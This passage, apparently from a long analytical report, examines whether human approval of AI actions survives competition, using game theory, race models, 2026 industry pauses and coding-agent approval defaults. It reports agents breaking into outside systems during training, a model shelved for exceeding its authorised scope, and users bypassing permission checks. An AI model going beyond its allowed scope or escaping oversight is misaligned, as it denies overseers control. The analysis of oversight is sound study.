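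Paying the clerk for good results doesn't easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose the clerk values the effort of carefully checking a payment at $0.30, and careful checking catches half of the bad payments. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, her effort changes the outcome once in 2,000 payments, so she would need a bonus of $600 for every correct payment to justify the effort. If one in 5,000 is bad, she would need $3,000. An employer could instead plant errors and pay her for finding them, since she would then see errors often enough to make careful checking worth the effort.

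The reviewer also has to stay able to do the job herself. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who gains skill by handling cases in which the AI fails and loses it when she leaves the work to the AI. As the AI improves, she sees fewer of these failures, so she has to work more cases herself to stay competent. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to work more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI. That figure comes from a model, not from hospital data, but a department that followed it would give up most of the time the AI was meant to save.

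A decision that is sensible for each payment can still increase total harm. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

### Why firms keep a person

Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once may slow or even stop the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Resistance was considerable in 2025. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed systems they studied took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. At some firms, agents only suggested actions and engineers carried them out. Systems that dealt with outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical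 steps, because losing customers' trust would be damaging.

These firms mostly kept people involved because the agents were not reliable enough. When asked for their top development priority, 38% of practitioners named technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, but their figures leave room for doubt. A firm that keeps a reviewer because errors are frequent has less reason to do so once they become rare. The interviews and survey also ended in November 2025, drew partly on the researchers' professional networks, and covered agents built on models that have since been surpassed.

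Costly errors can lead companies to restore human approval. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that kept millions of customers from checking out or opening their accounts for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with changes made with generative AI. Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not its root cause. Whatever the cause, Amazon itself bore much of the loss, which gave it a reason to pay for review that a firm whose errors mostly harm others would lack.

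Liability can also give a firm a reason to keep human review when someone else bears the first loss. If a supplier can recover the cost of a wrong payment from the firm, the firm's share of *L* rises and review becomes worthwhile again. Some organisations also want a person to answer for the work, whether or not review is worthwhile by this calculation. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every change, citing security and the need for human responsibility. By contrast, they report that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

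The wish for someone to blame works differently, because it does not depend on the catch rate. Let *B* be the part of a loss that a firm avoids, when something goes wrong, by pointing to the person who approved it. The firm then gains from keeping her if:

*p* × (*c* × *L* + *B*) > *k*

Suppose the clerk has so little time that she catches nothing, but her signature saves the company $1,000 in each dispute over a bad payment. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, her approval is worth $1.00 per payment and costs $0.50. The company would keep her, but it would lose money by giving her more time unless she then caught enough errors to cover the added cost. Liability rules that let a company use a signature to shift the loss can therefore preserve oversight in name only. If the rules leave the loss with the company, it benefits from a reviewer only when she stops bad payments.

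## Whether advisory-only AI can survive competition

A firm that gains from keeping its clerk may still have to let her go if a competitor stops paying for review, cuts its prices and takes the firm's customers. Companies that sell AI systems face similar pressure. Suppose two of them, A and B, sell invoice software to small businesses. Each must choose between an advisory product, which proposes payments, and an autonomous one, which makes them. Advisory products can last in this market only if neither firm would gain by switching to an autonomous product while the other kept selling an advisory one. Game theorists call a stable arrangement like this a Nash equilibrium. A stable arrangement can still be bad for both firms, because they might both earn more under another that neither can reach alone.

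### Two games between two firms

In the first game, the autonomous product attracts customers who want the work done for them, and its seller pays for few of its mistakes. The figures are invented and show yearly profits in millions of euros, with A's profit listed first.

| Game one | B sells advice | B sells autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A sells advice | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sells autonomy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

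Firms A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If both sell advice, each earns 3. If A switches to selling agents, it earns 4 and B earns 1, so B switches too. They then share the same customers as before but pay more to run agents, so each earns 2. Neither will go back, because a firm that returned to selling advice while the other sold agents would earn 1.

A penalty on autonomy can change the outcome. If it exceeds 1, a firm that switches alone ends up with less than 3, so it stays with advice. If both firms already sell autonomy, each has less than 1 left after the penalty and does better by going back to advice. The threshold applies to the expected penalty, so if the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

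| Game two | B sells advice | B sells autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A sells advice | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A sells autonomy | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the second game, if only one firm switches, its payoff drops from 4 to 3 when it leaves advice and from 2 to 1 when it leaves autonomy. The outcome is therefore stable whenever both firms make the same choice, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will sell advice with probability *q*, A expects 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from advice and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from autonomy, so advice has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above one half. A penalty above 1 would also move both firms from autonomy to advice here, and they would keep selling advice if the government later removed it. In the first game, both firms would switch back as soon as the penalty ended.

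Which game the firms are playing depends on how much accidents cost and who bears the cost. In game one, a wrong payment mostly hurts suppliers and other outsiders, so it costs the seller little. In game two, the loss falls on the customer, who knows which product caused it. A lone autonomous firm then earns 3 instead of 4, because it pays refunds and loses customers to its advisory rival. Two advisory firms earn 4 each instead of 3, because businesses buy more of a product that has never taken money from their accounts by mistake. When both firms sell autonomy, profits stay at 2, because angry customers can only move to the other firm's agent and each firm gains as many as it loses.

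A cost that comes with every autonomous sale, such as an insurance premium, works like the penalty in game one, because a firm pays the same amount whatever its rival sells. Accidents produce game two only if they cost a firm more when its customers can switch to a safer seller.

Firms also compete for more than one year. Suppose that in game one B would respond to A's switch by selling autonomy for good. A would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so it would profit from switching only if it expected the business to last, on average, less than one year after the first. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, notes that in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments the repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Hila also cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument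 that members of large groups have more reason to leave the effort to others. Two sellers might keep each other to advice through the threat of retaliation, but fifty would find this harder, because to punish one small firm the other forty-nine would also have to stop selling advice-only systems.

### What coming first is worth

Retaliation can't deter anyone if the contest ends with the first winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the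 enmity between teams.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

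*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they mind losing more, and when *μ* is low, so that cutting corners matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know everyone's capability. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

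| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when developers know how capable their rivals are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Today's AI developers publish their test scores, which puts them closer to the right-hand column.

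The model also suggests that liability can do only so much to stop teams from cutting corners. Teams cut corners even though a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, rather than shifting the loss onto outsiders. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster. A firm that expects to close unless it wins has little reason to fear a fine that would also close it.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about precautions in general. Applying their result to the choice between advisory and autonomous products means treating human approval as a precaution and assuming that one seller takes the whole market. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object that race models rely too heavily on the winner taking everything, noting that open-source and proprietary models already coexist, with different specialities and prices. An invoice-software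 firm that comes second still has customers, which in Armstrong's model means a low *e* and less reason to skip precautions. The race argument is therefore stronger for the few laboratories trying to build the most capable systems than for the many firms that sell products based on them.

### How approval can disappear without anyone deciding against it

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition can select for autonomous systems even if no firm reasons through a game of this kind. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI products meet all three. Invoice systems, for example, differ in how often they ask for approval, developers base each version on the last, and some versions win more customers and imitators.

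Suppose advisory products have 90% of the market and autonomous ones 10%. Advisory sales grow by 20% a year and autonomous sales by 50%. After ten years, each has about half the market, even though advisory sales have grown sixfold and no advisory firm has changed its product. If these growth rates hold, advisory-only firms will survive for a long time, but a shrinking share of payments will need a person's approval.

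Hendrycks expects customers to stop requiring human approval too. In a scenario he labels speculative, people check an AI's output carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and give the system access to bank accounts so it can carry out its plans. Companies that refuse to make these changes lose ground to competitors that make them.

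He also expects agents with looser rules to do better, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Han and colleagues describe experiments that make this more plausible. Delegating a task to AI made dishonest behaviour more likely, and people preferred agents whose design let them cheat without explicitly telling the agent to.

Hendrycks cites as historical evidence the move from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but that is different from giving up human approval. Another of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. Internet Explorer lost its dominance even though Microsoft had made it hard to avoid, partly because it had a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack.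 Users could notice those faults, so competition removed the less secure product.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to whole societies. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps so far behind that they can no longer compete. Taxes and regulation add to the pressure, because an employer pays taxes and social contributions on a clerk's wages and has to follow labour law, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. And once people expect software to take over a job, firms and workers invest less in the skills it requires, so a company that later wanted to bring back a human reviewer might find that nobody had trained for the work.

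Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that competition can also change the rules under which firms compete. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because firms and states cannot run without human work. As AI replaces that work, people lose the influence it gave them, and companies that profit can spend the money on influencing regulation and public opinion. In game one, a penalty of 1.1 keeps both firms selling advice. If their lobbying reduces it to 0.9, both switch to autonomy. Repeated across the economy, culture and government, such changes could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI ever seized power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

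Scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI describe mechanisms but do not measure how strong each one is. Companies that want a rule removed may face insurers, unions and customers who want to keep it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. An accident serious enough to stop deployment for several years would interrupt this process and give voters time to react.

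### Whether buyers can tell a careful product from a careless one

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect markets to help keep people in control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, so firms have a commercial reason to control it, which regulation can reinforce. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". In terms of the two games, they expect accidents to cost sellers enough to make careless autonomy unprofitable.

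For this to work, buyers have to be able to see which products are careless. Hila's model shows what can happen when each person's carelessness mostly affects others. Its players are people who use AI in their work. Each can check the output when the task requires it, or delegate as much as possible and accept whatever looks good enough. The payoffs rank as in game one. Everyone does better if everyone checks, because they can then rely on each other's work, but each person saves effort by skipping the checks. Careful users eventually delegate too, because they cannot match the output of those who already do. Hila calls this result delegation lock-in, and describes the value of delegating to one user as:

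*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, and *r* the benefit of working the same way as others. Suppose *C* is 1 and *r* is 0.03. As the number of delegators grows from 100 to 200, quality falls from 10 to 8 because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. But delegating is now worth 14 to each user, up from 13, so nobody has a reason to stop.

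Hila thinks lock-in could break down if undetected errors multiply and people can no longer tell one product from another. Even then, advisory products might not benefit, because customers won't pay extra for a clerk to check accounts if they can't tell checked accounts from unchecked ones.

A seller with a better product could try to prove it. Hila cites work by the economists Grossman and Milgrom on why other sellers should then follow. Once the best firm discloses its quality, buyers assume the worst of firms that stay silent, so the next-best firm discloses too. Hila doubts that AI companies will behave this way, because they can also increase usage with fluent, confident answers that only seem trustworthy. Independent figures on how many bad payments each product makes would therefore help a firm whose product really is safer.

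Hila accepts that better outcomes are possible. A minority of users who care about accuracy may keep checking, and institutions can change the payoffs with audits, penalties and disclosure rules. In a small group, agreeing to disclose AI use and record where information came from is a coordination problem, and its payoffs can rank as in game two. Talking may be enough to solve it. Hila gives no data for this, and the model does not include sellers. But if a product lets users turn approval off, their behaviour matters as much as the seller's.

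Some users seem to want control even when it makes them less successful. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when the players delegated their decisions to software agents, though individual gains were very unequal. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they would prefer to play the game themselves. A firm selling advisory-only AI could build a business on that preference, but people who state it in a questionnaire may not be willing to pay for it.

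### How fast customers are changing

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give laws and habits time to adjust. They compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to predict how individuals would behave and make decisions about them, such as whether someone would commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand their tests. Generative AI reached people faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but they used it for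 only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that these examples come from the most cautious buyers, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly, it says, without their institutions' involvement. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The reply also disputes that badly controlled systems lose customers. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of violent abuse. Its owner briefly withdrew it, and according to AI Futures Project, millions of people then went back to relying on it for facts.

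Most of this evidence concerns advice. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks what she has missed is using a recommendation tool, and she still writes the prescription herself. Rapid adoption of such tools creates customers for advisory products. It also weakens the protection that cautious institutions seem to offer, because a doctor who can start using an adviser without asking the hospital may be able to start using an agent the same way. Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are also predictions that inform a person's decision. Neither set of figures measures how soon customers stop approving each action, which could happen years after they adopt a product or on the first day.

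The AI Futures Project's forecast depends less on ordinary customers than on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The group expects laboratories to use AI to speed up their own research, with few regulations to slow them. That would put the laboratories in something like the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, even if hospitals remained cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so faster progress inside a laboratory would not quickly change the rest of the economy. The disagreement matters for advisory products because a laboratory can use the agents it sells before any outside buyer trusts them.

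*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. A government that reasons this way has a motive to hand decisions to AI, even if every business in the country prefers AI that only advises.

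### What rivals did in 2026

The leading AI companies' conduct in 2026 provides some evidence for both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A firm in game one would reason the same way, because being careful alone leaves it with the lowest profit in the table.

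Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says OpenAI shelved the public release of a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' agents reached or broke into outside computer systems during training and testing.

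Neither company waited for all its rivals to agree before pausing, which the simplest race model would not predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a company has a commercial reason not to sell a product it cannot control fits better. Han and colleagues add that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, in which case developers would bear some of the harm from their own accidents. However, the August pauses lasted only weeks, and competitors went on releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days before news of OpenAI's second pause.

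Some AI companies also tried to promote joint restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. This resembles the opening moves of tit for tat, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Coordinating the pace would be a larger one and requires other companies to agree. Within days, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

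On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These pledges and pauses concern the pace of development and its safeguards, not a return to advice-only products. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and none of the companies promised to stop selling agents. The events matter for advisory products mainly as a test of whether rivals can restrain themselves when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

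An agreement without penalties could work in game two but not in game one. In game one, it doesn't change the profits, so every firm that signs still gains by breaking its promise. In game two, a firm will keep its promise if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and a public signature might be enough to convince it. Reports from outside auditors would be more convincing, if the firms let their rivals see them.

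## Coding agents: how approval of each step ceased to be the default

Software development is the best-documented case so far of a market moving from AI that advises to AI that acts. Programmers adopted AI agents before most other professions did, the companies that sell the agents publish their default settings, and one company has released figures on how customers use its agents.

The first popular AI coding products were recommendation tools. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program in grey text and added them to the file only when the programmer pressed a key. The programmer also ran the program herself. The agents that followed in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can edit files and run commands on her computer, including commands that install software or delete a folder.

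At first these agents mostly asked before acting. By default, Claude Code requested approval for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) lists three early Codex settings, which let customers move from advice to autonomy within the same product. Under "suggest", the agent could read files but needed permission to change anything. Under "auto-edit", it could change files in the project folder but asked before going further. Under "full-auto", it worked in that folder without asking.

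### What customers did with the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people were using these controls six months before the company changed its default. It draws on two kinds of record. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see whether the user switched approval off and when they interrupted. When other companies build agents on its models, it sees only individual tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run code, send a message or use another program. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these calls and had its model Claude judge how complex and risky each one was and whether a person was involved.

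Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

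The sample of tool calls supports the same conclusion. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The figure for all calls was 73%. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

"Some human involvement" is a much looser test than approval, and the percentages are probably too high even for that test. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

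One reading of these figures is that people lose control as they get used to the product. They approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience, and they are least involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's steps pass without intervening.

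Anthropic prefers another reading, in which people switch from approving actions to monitoring them, or from being in the loop to being on the loop. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions need not mean worse work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

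The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it seems. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she turns approval off, she has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction, so the rate can rise even if she is watching less closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they do so in about 3% of turns.

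The most experienced users may also have been unlike other users from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. People so keen to use an agent may have trusted it early.

Choosing between the two readings would require a catch rate for people who monitor, but Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers measured the catch rate only for people who approve commands one at a time.

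Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives some support to the monitoring view. Based on a model's classification of the transcripts, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Each message from an apparent novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an apparent expert. Experts' sessions also succeeded more than twice as often as novices' by the study's strictest measure. The people who delegated most were therefore often those best able to judge the result. But the study excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of total use. In those sessions, there may be nobody present to interrupt the agent.

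### The change of default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic began a trial of auto mode, in which an automated check decides on each action in place of the user. Anthropic's stated reason was that, under the old default, a programmer could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for her approval. Some programmers had already avoided these interruptions by turning off approval requests altogether, using an option labelled as dangerous.

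From 10 July, every Claude Code user could turn on auto mode. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging customers on those plans for the extra computing the check requires. Companies on the Enterprise plan or using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them over later. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change beyond programming.

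Anthropic justified the change by arguing that manual approval had largely stopped working. It cited the experiment, users' approval of 97% of permission prompts, and their settings. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for some commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

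These figures all describe ordinary use. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. The sessions with prompts turned off are better evidence that manual approval was failing, because the programmers in them weren't reviewing commands at all.

Auto mode would add a safeguard for an engineer who had been bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers to do this. But the new default did not automatically switch people who had chosen to bypass the checks, because Anthropic left existing choices in place, apart from a one-time prompt that some users might see. It switched people who had never changed the setting, many of whom were presumably still approving actions by hand.

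Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't describe the comparison, and these users weren't randomly assigned to auto mode. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their coworkers even before they adopted it. If auto mode attracts similar people, its users would submit more pull requests even if it made no difference to their work.

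The programmer Simon Willison commented on the announcement on his weblog the next day. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worried most about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about them. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limit works even when the human or machine approving an action makes a mistake.

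### How Codex differed

OpenAI had built a limit of this kind into Codex. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's usual default lets it edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Those requests go to the user unless she has chosen the automated reviewer.

| Default setting | What the agent may do unasked | Who decides on the rest |
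|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before 14 August 2026 | Little beyond reading files | The user |
| Claude Code from 14 August, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Whatever the automated check allows | Mostly the automated check |
| Codex in mid-2026 | Edit files and run commands in the project folder, without network access | The user |

The Codex default gives the user fewer approval requests, each for a step outside the area where the agent can do only limited damage. Her approval is therefore more likely to reflect a real decision. But the agent is still partly autonomous, since it may work for hours inside the folder without her approval. From mid-August, neither company's default for individual customers required a person to approve every step.

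OpenAI released its automated reviewer in late April, about a month after Anthropic's trial of auto mode began. OpenAI says sessions with the reviewer on stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that the reviewer was still optional in early August.

Two companies could release similar features within weeks of each other because they are racing or because their customers have the same complaint. Vorwerck (2026) describes that complaint in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. Once sessions last for hours, or several run at once, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. This is Gwern's argument about the slowest step, and it would apply even to a company without competitors.

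Anthropic and OpenAI still competed to offer the safest agent. Anthropic's August announcement included test results in which Claude Code resisted attacks better than Codex did, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that sellers have a commercial reason to keep AI under control. But a customer who accepts that an agent is safe has less reason to pay for an AI system that only advises.

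### Reviewing the finished work

A company that stops approving each command can still review what the agent produces. Anthropic reports that at Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents run in auto mode and hand engineers finished pull requests. Nuro's agents work overnight. This safeguard depends on how well engineers review the pull requests.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, a shrinking share of pull requests got even this final review. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. AI accounts for only part of that growth. The researchers compared the output of 802 developers before and after each adopted AI, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026, though some of their other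 methods gave smaller effects.

As the load on each reviewer doubled, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. These findings don't fit the idea that reviewers had come to trust AI-written code. Human review became rarer because people could not keep up with the volume, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

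Open-source projects show a more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and larger organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between this group and everyone else.

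*On Autopilot? (2026)*, another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted work from people with little ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. This divides attention badly, because newcomers are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

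### Mistakes that programmers can undo

Programmers can risk delegating more than most people because they can usually reverse what an agent does. They keep their code under version control, which records every change and can restore any earlier version, and they can test a program before releasing it.

Codex's defaults reflect how easily a mistake can be undone. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit a folder freely if it is under version control. Otherwise, it recommends a read-only setting, in which Codex answers questions and needs approval to change anything. This setting is close to an advisory design, though the seller and the model are the same in both cases.

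Version control lowers the loss from one harmful output (*L* in the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile), so approval of each step is seldom justified. People who expect competition to end human approval would have predicted that step-by-step approval would stop being the default for coding agents. But so would people who expect approval to last wherever errors are serious, because most errors in this work cause little harm. The case therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

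Approval of each step was Claude Code's default for about 18 months after the product's release in February 2025. Users who disliked it could click "don't ask again", write a standing permission or start the session with the checks off, and large numbers did so before Anthropic changed the default. In the two-firm games, customers could get autonomy only by buying a different product, but Claude Code already included it as an option. A seller who wants a product to stay advisory has to leave out the ability to act and accept that some customers will go to a rival for it.

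It is uncertain how far this pattern extends beyond programming. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output can take considerable effort. Nearly half of the tool calls in its February sample came from software development, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but that figure depends heavily on this mix of work and would be much higher for an agent that mainly paid suppliers.

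## Driving, aviation and weapons: where the human stayed and where not

Nobody can undo a car crash, a mid-air collision or an air strike, whereas a programmer can restore yesterday's code. The risk of irreversible harm has not been enough to keep the final decision with a person in all three fields. Taxis without drivers carry passengers in American cities, and armed forces are giving software more of the work of an attack, but airliners still fly with two pilots.

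### Drivers who stopped watching

Drivers steer, brake and watch for hazards, often with only a second or two to respond. A mistake can kill the driver, passengers or anyone else on the road. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states decide who may drive and whether a company may operate driverless cars.

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, did not originally aim to remove the driver. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts that in autumn 2012 the project lent Lexus cars to employees from other teams for the motorway part of their commute. They drove onto the motorway, settled into a lane and switched the software on. All had signed forms promising to be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them. One man still turned round at 65 miles an hour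 to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) mentions others who napped or put on makeup.

People can stop paying attention even when their own safety depends on it. Several of Google's employees stopped watching while risking their lives, whereas Anthropic's testers had little to lose by approving a dangerous command.

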